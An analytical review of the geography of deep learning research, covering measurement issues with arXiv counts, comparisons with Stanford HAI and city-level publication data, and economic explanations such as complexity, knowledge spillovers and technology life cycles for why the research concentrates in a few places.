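The division of London into boroughs affects only the regional curves. If the boroughs outside the top 30 regions produced 3% of deep learning papers and 2% of all computer science papers, joining them to the rest of London would widen the gap by about one percentage point. But boundaries can also exaggerate the gap. California counts as one region, although Stanford and San Diego are more than 600 kilometres apart. A state that specialises in deep learning raises the deep learning curve more when it counts as a single place. Comparing metropolitan areas or circles of equal size would be fairer.

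### Mislabelled papers

The topic model must have made some mistakes, since it judged papers by the words in their abstracts. If the mistakes are random with respect to place, they narrow the gap. Suppose a fraction a of the papers labelled as deep learning are really about something else, and a fraction b of the remaining papers are really about deep learning. For a fixed group of leading countries,

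measured gap with the rest = (1 − a − b) × true gap with the rest

With a at 20% and b at 5%, a true gap of 10 points would shrink to 7.5.

Counting mistakes could widen the gap if they varied by country, for instance if researchers in the leading countries were more likely to mention neural networks in passing. This is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the gap also appears under the stricter definition in the researchers' notebook.

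Studies also differ in what they count as deep learning. Klinger and colleagues note that an earlier keyword study, by Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern, placed computer vision outside deep learning. In the arXiv data, computer vision is one of the main areas where researchers use deep learning. Two studies could therefore find different geographies even if neither mislabelled a paper.

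### The citation filter

Klinger and colleagues left the less-cited half of papers out of the curves to remove low-quality work, but citations also depend on where the authors work. Across science as a whole, most countries mainly cite domestic research, according to *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026). Other countries favour American work and, of the six most active countries, cite China and Japan least.

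When researchers prefer to cite work from their own country, countries that publish more benefit because their papers have more compatriots to cite them. *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact* (2026) separates this effect of size from real preference by randomly reshuffling the citation network. Every country cites its own work more than this random baseline predicts. China's preference is no stronger than that of other major producers, and it has been falling. Some of the excess domestic citation may be justified, since a country that leads a field will have produced much of the work worth citing.

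The filter therefore probably raises the leading countries' share, but it does so in both fields. Suppose 60% of papers from the leading countries pass, and 40% of papers from elsewhere. If the leading countries produce 60% of deep learning papers and 50% of other computer science papers, their shares after filtering are 69% and 60%. Both shares are much too high, but the gap between them only shrinks from 10 points to 9. To create a gap where none exists, the filter would have to favour the leading countries more in deep learning than in other subjects.

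The citation filter may contribute to the gap, but two things count against it as a full explanation. Even without the filter, China's share of deep learning papers was more than double its share of other papers. And if other countries undercite Chinese work, the filter removes papers from the country that contributes most clearly to the gap. The last years of the curves deserve more caution because the researchers were exploring the data in July 2018, when papers from 2017 had been collecting citations for at most 18 months.

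### Which problems matter most

Uneven use of arXiv between countries is the most serious problem with the counting method. It could produce a large gap in every year, and the available figures on arXiv use aren't broken down by country. The overrepresentation of theory comes next, followed by the citation filter. Small numbers matter a lot for the years before 2012 and for regions, but not much for countries in 2017. Regional boundaries can't explain the national gap. Overlap, missing companies and random labelling errors rank last because they mostly make the gap look smaller.

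An analyst could settle several of these questions with public data. Klinger and colleagues released their code, and someone with the matched papers could remove the citation filter, compare deep learning with the rest of computer science, and draw same-size samples for each year. Reweighting arXiv's categories to match their share of published research would show how much the excess of theory papers affects the gap.

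To test arXiv's coverage by country, an analyst could start from complete conference proceedings in DBLP, add the authors' countries from OpenAlex, and compare the papers that are on arXiv with those that are not. Li and colleagues have already linked authors across arXiv, DBLP and OpenAlex, so the matching is feasible, though missing affiliations would leave some uncertainty. Countries would be hardest to establish for company papers, because someone would have to collect the addresses printed on them.

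## Other publication counts up to 2026

Counts from other databases avoid arXiv's uneven coverage, but no published study appears to have repeated the comparison between deep learning and computer science. Nearly all the other counts cover all of AI and leave out the rest of computer science. They can show which places lead and whether the leaders' share is growing, but not whether deep learning and computer science still differ in geographic concentration.

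### An earlier count by keyword

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, wanted to know whether deep learning was becoming a general purpose technology. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic literature, for journal articles and books that matched a list of AI keywords. They found 95,840 publications from 1990 to 2015, of which 61% were about learning, 22% about robotics and 12% about symbolic systems, which manipulate logical symbols. Most of the rest were about AI in general.

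The learning group is the closest of these to deep learning. It covers programs modelled on the nervous system, including older neural networks with few layers.

Cockburn and colleagues counted a publication as American if at least one author gave the United States as their main location. They put the American share at 25%, although their totals (22,436 out of 95,840) give 23%. Both figures are well below the one-third share that Klinger and colleagues found on arXiv, but the two collections have little in common. The keyword search by Cockburn and colleagues did not cover conference papers, the main outlet for much of computer science, and 56% of the publications it found were in other subjects, such as telecommunications and neurology.

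The study groups every country except the United States as "international", so it is almost useless for measuring concentration. With an American share of 23%, the Herfindahl index could be anywhere from about 0.05, if the other 77% came from a great many countries, to 0.64, if it all came from one.

Cockburn and colleagues found that until 2000, learning research made up about the same share of AI publications in the United States as elsewhere. The American share then fell well behind and caught up only around 2013. They suggest that American interest in learning research rose and fell with fashion, which gave other countries, notably Canada, a chance to build strength in it. The number of AI papers in applied fields rose sharply from 2009, and most of the increase came from researchers outside the United States.

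This fits Klinger and colleagues' finding that American specialisation in deep learning rose after 2012. It is harder to reconcile with their finding that deep learning was already more concentrated than computer science in 2009, because a field tends to be less concentrated when the largest producer of research publishes relatively little in it, as the United States did in learning that year. China or another large producer could have published enough to offset this. But the arXiv figures for those years are based on few papers, so the discrepancy may also be partly due to chance.

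Cockburn and colleagues also collected 13,615 AI patents from the US patent office. American firms held 59% of them and Chinese firms 0.4%. In Stanford HAI's worldwide count for 2024, China has 74% of newly granted AI patents and the United States 12%. Some of the difference comes from ten years of Chinese growth, but much of it must come from the first count covering only US patents, since inventors usually file at home first.

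### Papers and citations in 2024

Stanford HAI counts English-language AI publications in OpenAlex, using software that classifies each one by its title and abstract. The total rose from about 102,000 in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024. Of the 2024 publications, about 124,000 are in journals, and conferences and preprint archives such as arXiv account for roughly 62,000 each. The count covers much more than arXiv, but it leaves out papers in Chinese, which must lower China's share.

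| | Share of AI publications, 2024 | Share of those with a known country | Share of AI citations, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 29% | 20.6% |
| Europe | 11.1% | 18% | 19.5% |
| India | 7.6% | 12% | not given |
| United States | 7.3% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Rest of the world | 17.1% | 28% | not given |
| Unknown | 39.3% | | not given |

Stanford HAI uses whole counting, yet the first column adds up to 100%, so the percentages must be shares of all the credits, not of the publications. The second column is a recalculation that is accurate only if the publications without a country are split among countries in the same proportions as the others, which nobody has checked.

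China's lead in citations is fairly new. An earlier count, *Tracking developments in artificial intelligence research*, ranked China first in the number of AI papers but behind the United States and Britain in citations. American papers still receive more citations relative to their number. The American share of citations is 1.7 times its share of publications, while China's is 1.2 times.

According to Stanford HAI, the American share of publications fell by 3 percentage points in a single year. Part of this drop may be an artefact, because the proportion of publications with no known country jumped in the same year, which lowers every country's share. If that proportion had been 25% in 2023, for example, the American share of publications with a known country would have fallen from about 13.7% to 12%, less than 2 points.

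### The hundred most-cited papers

Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year, a far stricter cutoff than the median used for the arXiv curves. In 2024, those 100 were 0.04% of the total.

| Publications in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |
| Eight other listed places, combined | 47 | 36 | 35 | 68 |
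| Total credits | 144 | 128 | 119 | 155 |

The United States still leads, but its count has fallen every year, from 64 to 46. China's rose from 33 to 41, with nearly all of the increase in 2024. The totals exceed 100 because of whole counting.

The most-cited papers became less concentrated in 2024, when the Herfindahl index for the ten listed places fell to 0.19 after staying between 0.27 and 0.29 from 2021 to 2023. Australia went from 2 papers to 14. Some of the change also reflects wider co-authorship, because adding an Australian co-author to an American paper gives Australia a credit without reducing the United States' count.

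With only a hundred papers, a large country's count could easily change by five or so by chance. The American decline is so large and steady that it is unlikely to be chance, but China's gain of eight is less certain. The 2024 list may also change as newer papers collect citations.

### Cities

The largest city-level count is by AlShebli, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Beijing's central role in global artificial intelligence research*. They counted 2.2 million conference and journal papers from 1990 to 2019 that Microsoft Academic Graph labelled as AI, and assigned each to the city of its last author, who usually heads the laboratory.

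Beijing has produced the most AI papers since 2002 and received the most citations since 2007, counting only citations from a paper's first two years. In 2019 it published three times as many papers as Shanghai, which came second. But Beijing produced only about 5% of the world's AI papers in 2017.

AlShebli and colleagues tracked the 20 cities with the most citations in 2017. These cities consistently produced 18% to 20% of the world's AI papers, but their share of citations stayed at about 20% until 2013 and then rose above 30% by 2017.

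The increase is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers chose the 20 cities that led in 2017, the final year. Different cities would have led in 1995 or 2010, so picking a new top 20 for each year would raise the earlier figures and leave the 2017 figure unchanged.

Mountain View, where Google has its headquarters, came second in citations in 2017. It had half as many citations as Beijing from about a tenth as many papers, or roughly five times as many citations per paper. Mountain View and Redmond, where Microsoft is based, were the only two of the 20 cities that all the others cited more than expected from their output. The regional arXiv curves leave these companies out, so they omit some of the field's most influential research. AlShebli and colleagues included the companies, but the mapping service they used to locate affiliations may have placed papers from Google's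 other offices in California.

Recent figures for cities are more limited. AI World (2026) ranks Beijing, Shanghai, Nanjing, Xi'an and Guangzhou as the Chinese cities with the most AI research in 2025, and finds that research was more widely spread across the country than investment. The ranking suggests that strong regional universities can sustain research far from the main financial centres. It does not compare AI research with computer science.

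### Is research spreading out?

Stanford HAI writes in the overview of its research chapter that the research landscape is "becoming more geographically distributed". This appears to contradict Klinger and colleagues, who found that deep learning research was becoming concentrated in fewer places up to 2017.

Stanford HAI follows the statement by noting that China now leads in publications, citations and patents, and that Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers per head. Neither fact shows that research is spreading out. When one country overtakes another, concentration falls while their shares converge and rises again as the new leader pulls ahead. If the United States goes from 40% to 20% of a field and China from 20% to 40%, the Herfindahl index returns to its original value. A small country can also have many researchers per head but produce a tiny share of the world's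 papers. Later in the chapter, Stanford HAI writes that relatively few countries account for a disproportionate share of activity.

The top-100 lists are better evidence of dispersal, but they do not contradict the arXiv curves. They begin four years after the curves end, and they cover all of AI. The measures also differ. If papers move from the United States to Australia or Hong Kong, the Herfindahl index falls, but the top-10 share may not change.

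Both claims could also be true because the two sources count different papers. Klinger and colleagues dropped the less-cited half of papers before drawing their curves, while Stanford HAI's publication shares include all publications. In AlShebli and colleagues' city data, the leading cities' share of citations grew by half while their share of papers hardly changed. A count of all papers could therefore show research holding steady or spreading out while influential research became more concentrated.

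So the two findings are compatible, but nothing here shows that the consolidation in deep learning has reversed. Checking this would require calculating the top-10 share and the Herfindahl index for every year from a single database. Stanford HAI planned to release its figures for all countries by the end of 2026, which would make that calculation possible for AI.

### The missing comparison with computer science

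Recent studies mostly compare parts of AI with each other. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. It compares computer vision, machine learning, language processing, web search and general AI on measures such as citations and collaboration, but includes no subjects outside AI.

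*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) comes closer to a cross-check. It covers 494,311 papers from AI conferences and journals between 1990 and 2021, with credit for joint papers split between countries. Six countries (the United States, China, Britain, Japan, Germany and France) produced 60% of the papers. In Klinger and colleagues' notebook, the top five countries alone had almost 69% of deep learning papers. Deep learning therefore looks more concentrated than AI as a whole, but the two counts differ in years, sources and treatment of joint papers, and any of these could explain the nine-point gap.

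Zhou and colleagues also sorted the papers into 150 topics and found that China already specialised in computer vision in the 2000s, before deep learning became the dominant method there. This supports Klinger and colleagues' view that China's strength in deep learning predates the boom. It also suggests an explanation for part of the gap that doesn't involve proximity. If a country that publishes many papers specialises in a subject, and researchers in that subject then adopt deep learning, the country's share of deep learning research rises even if nobody moves or changes topic.

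An analyst could repeat the original comparison with OpenAlex. Stanford HAI already separates AI from other computer science publications and counts the AI publications by country. Counting the others by country too would show whether AI is more concentrated than the rest of computer science. Testing the original claim would then require only a label for deep learning publications, though the problem of missing countries would remain.

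### Papers and notable models

Counts of AI models by country look very different from counts of papers. The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which its staff choose for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citations. Stanford HAI's original chapter used this list to credit the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30 and South Korea with 5. The online edition, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), has 59 for the United States and 35 for China, which is nearly the same ratio. Epoch AI keeps adding models to its list, including older ones, which probably explains the increase.

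In the original figures, the United States and China together account for up to 84% of the 95 models, compared with about 41% of AI publications with a known country. China has more than twice as many publications as the United States, but the United States has 1.7 times as many models as China.

Companies explain much of the difference. They produced 87 of the 95 models on their own and another five with universities. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42. But companies produced only 11.5% of the 2024 AI publications with a known affiliation, while universities produced 68%.

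Counting models also has limits as a measure of research. One model can be the work of hundreds of people over several years, and Epoch AI's list leaves out most of what researchers do, including theory and small experiments. Its editors also choose the models by hand, so the list reflects their judgement.

### Research that companies do not publish

Several pieces of evidence suggest that companies now withhold more of their research, which would make their papers a less complete record of where their researchers work.

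According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), a summary of a Financial Times report, Google's AI laboratory now delays certain papers by six months and requires several approvals before publication. The Financial Times had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (*DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, The Next Web, 2025). The delay only postpones when a paper is counted, but the extra approvals could prevent some papers from being published at all.

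Companies also disclose less about the models they release. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without the code used to train them. Stanford University (2025) reports that AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 on a transparency index that year, significantly lower than the year before. The index covers topics such as training data and environmental impact, so it is only indirect evidence about research papers.

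Conference records support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The proportion of experimental papers with at least one company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since declined. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may have become more reluctant to publish work close to their products because AI research has become so profitable.

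They describe this as a fall in the number of company papers, but their chart shows percentages. The five conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014, so companies could have published more papers every year and still lost share. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of industry-funded papers at top AI conferences also declined after 2020, although it rose overall from 0.6% in 1998 to 9% in 2022. The researchers suggest preprints and cost-cutting as possible reasons, and warn that the decline does not necessarily mean a smaller role for industry.

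In Stanford HAI's top-100 lists, the number of papers classified as industry fell from 19 in 2022 to 6 in 2024. This overstates the decline in companies' involvement. Google alone had seven papers in the 2024 list and Microsoft had five, so Stanford HAI must have put some of their joint papers with universities in another category. Companies still take part in highly cited research, but they seem to publish less of it alone.

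Unpublished work is unlikely to overturn China's lead in the number of papers. About a quarter of American AI publications come from industry, compared with 18% of Chinese ones. If American companies published only a third of the papers they could, while everyone else published everything, including the missing papers would raise American output by 50%, from 12 to 18 papers for every 29 from China.

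Unpublished work could affect measures of concentration more, depending on which papers the measures cover. Adding a few papers to a country raises the Herfindahl index only if the country's share is larger than the index. For all AI publications with a known country, the American share is about 0.12 and the index is at least 0.115, so adding missing American papers would hardly change it. In the 2024 top 100, the American share of the credits is 0.30 and the index is 0.19, so missing American papers would make the most-cited research look less concentrated than it is.

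Some of the recent dispersal in the top 100 may have occurred because American companies stopped publishing their most important results. Papers from other countries would then take their places on the list, even if nobody had moved. Between 2022 and 2024, the American count fell by 12 and the industry count by 13. The similarity may be a coincidence, because Stanford HAI does not show how many of the lost industry papers were American.

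## Why proximity might matter, and what each explanation predicts

Klinger and colleagues draw on four ideas that could explain why deep learning research is concentrated. Complex research may need people to work in the same place. Developers of a general purpose technology may need to be near its users. A discovery may help neighbours more than distant groups, or a maturing technology may settle in a few places for reasons unrelated to distance. All four could produce the same top-10 share, so telling them apart takes other kinds of evidence.

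### Complexity and know-how

The complexity explanation starts from the limits of what one person can know. *The new paradigm of economic complexity* (Balland, Broekel and colleagues, 2022) divides productive knowledge into tools, codes and know-how. Codes include anything written down, such as formulas, algorithms and manuals. People can ship tools and send codes, but know-how exists only in brains, and those who have it often cannot explain it. Economists call this tacit knowledge, and the usual example is knowing how to ride a bicycle. In deep learning, it might include a sense of why a network has stopped improving, or of which experiment is worth a week of computer time.

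One person can hold only so much know-how, so a society gains more when individuals specialise. A project that combines many specialisms must bring the specialists together. If they depend on each other's results and cannot write down everything they know, they will need to talk often, which is easier face to face. Complex research should therefore do best where all the necessary specialists are close by.

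Balland and colleagues describe a rule used in early work on economic complexity: a place can make a product only if it has every capability the product needs. If each of 100 places had an independent 80% chance of having any given capability, about 33 could carry out a project that needs five capabilities (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), but only about one could carry out a project that needs twenty (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.012).

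The rule assumes that a single place must have all the capabilities. If researchers in two places could work together as easily as neighbours, the pair would lack a capability only when both places lacked it, which has a 4% chance. The pair would have all twenty capabilities with a probability of 0.96²⁰, or 44%, compared with 1.2% for one place. Complexity therefore concentrates research much less if long-distance collaboration is easy.

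If complexity explains the gap, deep learning papers should have larger teams than other computer science papers, or teams with more varied expertise, and their authors should work closer together. Citations should also fall off faster with distance, because distant readers would find it harder to build on work that relies on know-how. If citations are proportional to d^(−β), where d is distance, then β should be larger for deep learning. Doubling the distance reduces citations by 7% when β is 0.1 and by 13% when β is 0.2.

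In a concentrated field, even randomly chosen partners often share a city, so short distances between co-authors would not be enough to show that proximity matters. The Herfindahl index across cities gives a rough estimate of how often random partners would share one. Suppose the index is 0.05 in deep learning and 0.03 in the rest of computer science, and that 20% of co-author pairs share a city in deep learning and 15% elsewhere. Co-authors would then share a city four times as often as expected by chance in deep learning and five times as often elsewhere, so deep learning collaborations would be less local relative to chance, despite the higher percentage.

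Team size is also an ambiguous measure, since a team may be large because the work is laborious. The variety of expertise on a team matches the explanation more closely.

Patent research complicates the prediction about citations. *Complexity, networks and knowledge flow* reports that people with close social ties to the source of an idea have the greatest advantage when the idea is moderately complex. Outsiders can work out simple ideas for themselves, and very complex ideas hardly spread even among insiders. *Informational Complexity and the Flow of Knowledge Across Social Boundaries* (2005) similarly reports that the advantage of being near the inventor peaks at intermediate complexity. So if deep learning is extremely complex, its citations might fall off more slowly with distance than those of a moderately complex field. Analysts have to measure complexity before they see the citations,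 because otherwise they could make either result fit.

### The open-code objection

Deep learning researchers put an unusual amount of what they know in writing. They post preprints, release code and test their models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of problems used to compare results. Klinger and colleagues also note this openness. *AI and International Trade* (Goldfarb and Trefler, 2017) adds that much of the software is open source and that companies can often rent the hardware through cloud services. A student thousands of kilometres away can run a new model on the day of its release. This counts against the complexity explanation, because written knowledge and code should spread easily.

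In Balland and colleagues' framework, a task needs tools, codes and know-how together in the short run, so having more of one does not make up for a lack of another. If everyone has the code, know-how still limits the spread of a technology. For example, a researcher may be able to run someone's code without knowing what to change in it. The economic geographer Boschma (2005), in *Proximity and Innovation*, similarly points out that people may need tacit knowledge to interpret written knowledge.

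This reply shows how know-how could still matter, but not that deep learning needs more of it than other computer science does, which must be true if know-how is to explain the gap. Deep learning plausibly needs more know-how than logic, because a published proof contains nearly everything a reader needs to check it, while a neural network's released code usually leaves out the failed attempts that led to it. The claim is less plausible for robotics, because a robot can't be downloaded as code can. If know-how drives concentration, robotics should depend on proximity at least as much as deep learning does.

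Released code also makes the objection testable. If written material can replace proximity, citations to papers with public code should decline less steeply with distance than citations to similar papers without it. Being near companies' researchers should also become more valuable as those companies publish less.

### Developers and users

The theory of general purpose technologies comes from a 1995 article by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Improving a technology gives its users more reason to invent applications, which in turn give its developers more reason to improve it. Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, explain that this feedback can lead both sides to invest because each expects the other to, or lead both to hold back. Even a successful technology can take a long time to bring much benefit. American factories gained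 little from electric power until they rearranged their layouts around small motors, decades after its introduction.

A small game shows the problem. A developer and a user each decide whether to invest. If both do, each gains 2. If only one does, that one loses 1. Waiting earns nothing. Let p be the probability that the other side will invest. Investing then pays on average if

2p − (1 − p) > 0

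which means that p must be above one third. If each side thinks the other has only a one in four chance of investing, both will wait, even though both would gain from investing.

Klinger and colleagues expect developers and users near each other to know more about each other's needs and opportunities. For example, a hospital that regularly meets a local research group may be more confident that the group will keep improving its image-recognition software.

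This explanation predicts that deep learning will be strong in regions with both related research and relevant industry, and that the two together will help more than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if related research alone raises a region's relative comparative advantage by 0.2 and relevant industry alone raises it by 0.1, a region with both should gain more than 0.3. The extra gain should be smaller in mature subjects, where developers and users already know what to expect from each other. Klinger and colleagues test for this pattern with a regional regression.

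The pattern, if found, would not by itself explain the gap. A general purpose technology has users in many industries and places, so if developers need to be near users, research should spread out as the uses multiply. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that varied local needs could be a reason to disperse research. Coordination with users would make deep learning more concentrated than computer science only if the industries that matter most to deep learning are concentrated.

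Vannuccini and Prytkova also doubt that AI is a general purpose technology. They use "AI" mainly to mean systems that learn from data, such as neural networks. They point out that a neural network usually performs the one task it was trained for, whereas a general purpose technology is a single component that many industries can use. This argument is much weaker now than when they made it in 2021, because one model can now translate, write software and interpret images.

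Their other argument has held up better. An AI system combines algorithms, computing power, data and a particular problem to solve, and each of these has its own suppliers and rules. They therefore compare AI to a large technical system, a kind of infrastructure like the internet. Such systems are expensive to set up and tend to give a few producers a lot of market power. If they are right about AI, research may cluster around organisations that control data and computing power, whether or not its users are nearby.

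### Local knowledge spillovers

People can also learn from research they took no part in. For example, a student trained by one group might join another across town, or a researcher might mention a failed experiment over lunch and save someone else a month of work. If these benefits stay mostly local, researchers in a large cluster become more productive, which attracts still more researchers.

Goldfarb and Trefler examine what this means for national policy. In one of the models they discuss, firm i produces

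qᵢ = Qᵃ F(Lᵢ, Kᵢ)

Here Lᵢ and Kᵢ are the firm's labour and capital, Q is the output of the industry, and a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much each firm benefits from the industry's output. The result depends on which firms Q covers. If Q covers only firms in the same country and a is 0.1, a country whose industry is twice as large as another's gets 7% more from the same labour and capital, because 2^0.1 is 1.07. Its firms can undercut their rivals and expand, which increases the advantage until, in the model, the larger country captures the whole world market. If Q covers the whole world, firms everywhere get the same benefit, so a large home industry gives no advantage.

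Subsidising AI research can therefore give a country a lasting advantage only if enough of the knowledge stays there. If half of the benefit in the example were global, the larger country's advantage would shrink from 7% to 3.5%. If Canadian discoveries moved freely to the United States and China, Canadian subsidies would help the world without giving Canada an advantage. The speed at which knowledge spreads also matters, because a country has far longer to profit from a discovery if its rivals take five years to catch up instead of a month.

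Goldfarb and Trefler also consider a model in which a few firms dominate because more data improves their products. Such dominance strengthens the case for subsidies, since a government can help a domestic firm capture profits that would otherwise go abroad. But the model assumes that no knowledge crosses borders, and this argument too would be weaker if knowledge spread quickly across the world.

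Goldfarb and Trefler do not settle how far AI knowledge travels. Papers, university courses and scientists who move abroad all spread it internationally. They cite an earlier study of memory chips, which found that the benefits of other firms' experience were entirely international. But AI experts cluster in places such as Silicon Valley and London, which Goldfarb and Trefler take as a sign of tacit knowledge. They also cite evidence that research in a field slows after a star scientist dies, which they read as evidence of local spillovers. But distant colleagues would lose the scientist's contributions too, so the slowdown alone does not show that the benefits were local.

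Klinger and colleagues cite concentration in support of local spillovers, which is much the same evidence that Goldfarb and Trefler use. Some of Goldfarb and Trefler's examples have a simpler explanation, which is that companies will follow a few exceptional people, who may stay put for personal reasons. Google's DeepMind is in London because its lead researcher lived there, and it opened an office in Edmonton because Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, lived there.

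Better evidence would come from groups that never collaborate. If spillovers are local, such groups should adopt a new method sooner when its inventors are nearby, and become more productive when research around them grows. If new methods reached distant groups as quickly as nearby ones, that would count against the explanation.

Sun and Trefler (2023), in *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade*, find large AI knowledge spillovers between firms, but large spillovers can also occur over long distances. Even if research knowledge travels freely, countries may still have reason to promote domestic use of AI. In the economic model of *AI meets trade* (2026), countries that lag in adopting AI benefit from foreign knowledge and cheaper imports, but need strong adoption of their own to stay competitive.

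### Other kinds of closeness

People can be close in ways that have nothing to do with physical distance. Boschma distinguishes five kinds of proximity:

- **Cognitive proximity** means having enough knowledge in common to understand each other.
- **Organisational proximity** means having ties within an organisation or a network of organisations, as two branches of one company do.
- **Social proximity** means trusting each other because of friendship, kinship or past experience.
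- **Institutional proximity** means having the same laws, rules, habits and values.
- **Geographical proximity** means being physically near each other.

Boschma argues that geographical proximity helps people learn from each other but is neither necessary nor sufficient. One study that Boschma cites found that partners in research projects could pass on tacit knowledge over long distances if they had similar expertise and a central authority gave them clearly divided tasks. They still had to meet, but only occasionally. Conversely, multinational companies often open a site in a region to access its knowledge and then fail to join the personal networks through which that knowledge circulates.

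Klinger and colleagues cite Boschma's article when they argue that developers and users benefit from proximity, but its main point is that other kinds of closeness can substitute for geographic proximity. For example, two deep learning researchers in a company's London and California offices have the same employer, and probably the same software and much of the same training. They may find it easier to work with each other than with a stranger across the street.

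The effect of distance is hard to measure because people tend to live near their friends and colleagues. If a study records only distance, some of the effects of friendship and a common employer will look like effects of distance. A fairer study would compare pairs of researchers with the same employer and similar expertise, to see whether those in the same city work together more often than those in different cities.

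Exchanging knowledge can also bring partners closer over time, including geographically, as Balland and Boschma describe in a later article also called *Proximity and Innovation*. Analysts should therefore measure the distance between two researchers before they first work together.

Too much proximity can do harm. People who know the same things have little to teach each other, and competitors with similar expertise may avoid each other for fear of leaks. Strong loyalties can keep out newcomers, and researchers who look only within their own region can miss developments elsewhere. Boschma calls this lock-in and recommends a mixture of local and distant contacts. If deep learning teams with members in several cities produced better work than teams in one city, proximity could still be useful, because the local teams might have too much of it.

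### The technology life cycle

A life cycle can concentrate research even if people gain nothing from working near each other. Klinger and colleagues take the idea from studies of industry, including those by William Abernathy and James Utterback (1978) and Steven Klepper (1996). Early carmakers, for example, experimented with petrol, steam and electric engines before settling on a standard, or dominant, design. Once an industry has such a design, competition shifts to production methods, which favours large firms.

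The same could happen in deep learning. A method that cuts the cost of training networks by 10% saves $10 million for a laboratory that spends $100 million on training, but only $100,000 for one that spends $1 million. If the method costs $1 million to develop, only the larger laboratory has reason to develop it. Large laboratories would pull ahead and small ones would drop out, leaving research in fewer places even if everyone at the large laboratories worked from home.

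The life cycle explanation predicts that newcomers' share of deep learning research should rise and then fall, while concentration falls and then rises, with both turning at about the time a dominant design appears. If computer science as a whole is more mature, deep learning should be less concentrated than computer science during deep learning's early, open phase. But in Klinger and colleagues' charts, deep learning was more concentrated throughout. Unless small numbers of papers account for this in the early years, a life cycle could explain the later rise in concentration but not the gap between the two fields.

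Goldfarb and Trefler's count of authors at AAAI, a major AI conference, gives less clear evidence of a rise in concentration. Between 2012 and 2017, the American share of authors fell from 41% to 34%, while China's rose from 10% to 23%. Their combined share increased from 51% to 57%, but the Herfindahl index calculated from the published shares fell slightly, from about 0.19 to 0.18. The count covers all of AI rather than deep learning alone. It also includes only those two years, so it would miss a dip and recovery between them.

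The timing is also hard to test without agreement on what the dominant design is, a question Klinger and colleagues leave for later work. If it is the kind of deep network that succeeded at image recognition in 2012, consolidation began almost at once. If it is the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlies most large language models, consolidation should have come mainly after the charts end. Without choosing a date in advance, an analyst could treat almost any rise in concentration as support for the theory.

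### Predictions that could fail

More than one explanation may be true, and evidence against one does not necessarily support another. The distance comparisons in the table account for where researchers already work.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Compared with the rest of computer science, deep learning has larger or more varied teams, shorter distances between co-authors and citations that fall off faster with distance | Deep learning turns out to be no more complex, or its teams are no more varied and its collaborations no more local than in other subjects |
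| Coordination between developers and users | Deep learning is strongest where related research and relevant industry share a region, and the combination helps more than the sum of the two | The combination brings no extra benefit, or distant users contribute as much as local ones |
| Local knowledge spillovers | Groups adopt methods sooner from nearby inventors, even without collaborating, and become more productive as research around them grows | New methods reach distant groups as quickly as neighbours, or growth in local research has no effect on productivity |
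| Technology life cycle | Newcomers gain ground at first, and concentration rises once a dominant design appears | Newcomers keep gaining ground after a dominant design appears, or concentration rises equally in subjects at other stages |

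## Evidence across many fields that complex work concentrates

Klinger and colleagues suggested that deep learning clusters because it is complex, and cited the economic geographers Pierre-Alexandre Balland and David Rigby in support. *The Geography of Complex Knowledge* (Balland and Rigby, 2017) measured how complex each American city's inventions are. That study and several others link complexity to concentration, mostly with American data. For complexity to explain why deep learning is more concentrated than the rest of computer science, deep learning would also have to be more complex, which is harder to show.

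### An index built from patent maps

Balland and Rigby sorted more than two million American patents from 1975 to 2010 into 366 metropolitan areas and 438 technology classes. They counted a city as specialised in a class if its RCA for patents in that class was above 1.

They then combined each city's diversity, which is the number of classes it specialises in, with each class's ubiquity, which is the number of cities that specialise in it. The average class had a ubiquity of about 83 between 2001 and 2010. An example limited to three cities and three classes shows how the two measures combine.

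| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Diversity | Average ubiquity of its classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City 1 | yes | yes | yes | 3 | 2.0 |
| City 2 | yes | yes | no | 2 | 2.5 |
| City 3 | yes | no | no | 1 | 3.0 |
| Ubiquity | 3 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Average diversity of its cities | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | | |

Class C looks hardest to reproduce, because the only city that specialises in it also specialises in every other class in the table. Class A looks easy, because even City 3 specialises in it. Repeating the averaging until the ranking settles refines the scores, as each class's score comes to depend on the scores of the cities that have it, which depend in turn on those cities' other classes. Balland and Rigby used a closely related calculation from matrix algebra, with scores from 0 to 100.

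Between 2001 and 2010, Austin, San José, San Francisco and Rochester in Minnesota all scored above 70 for complexity. Most of the ten most complex patent classes were in computing and electronics. Most of the ten were also among the busiest 10% of classes, but few cities specialised in them. Detroit ranked 39th in patents per worker but 209th in complexity.

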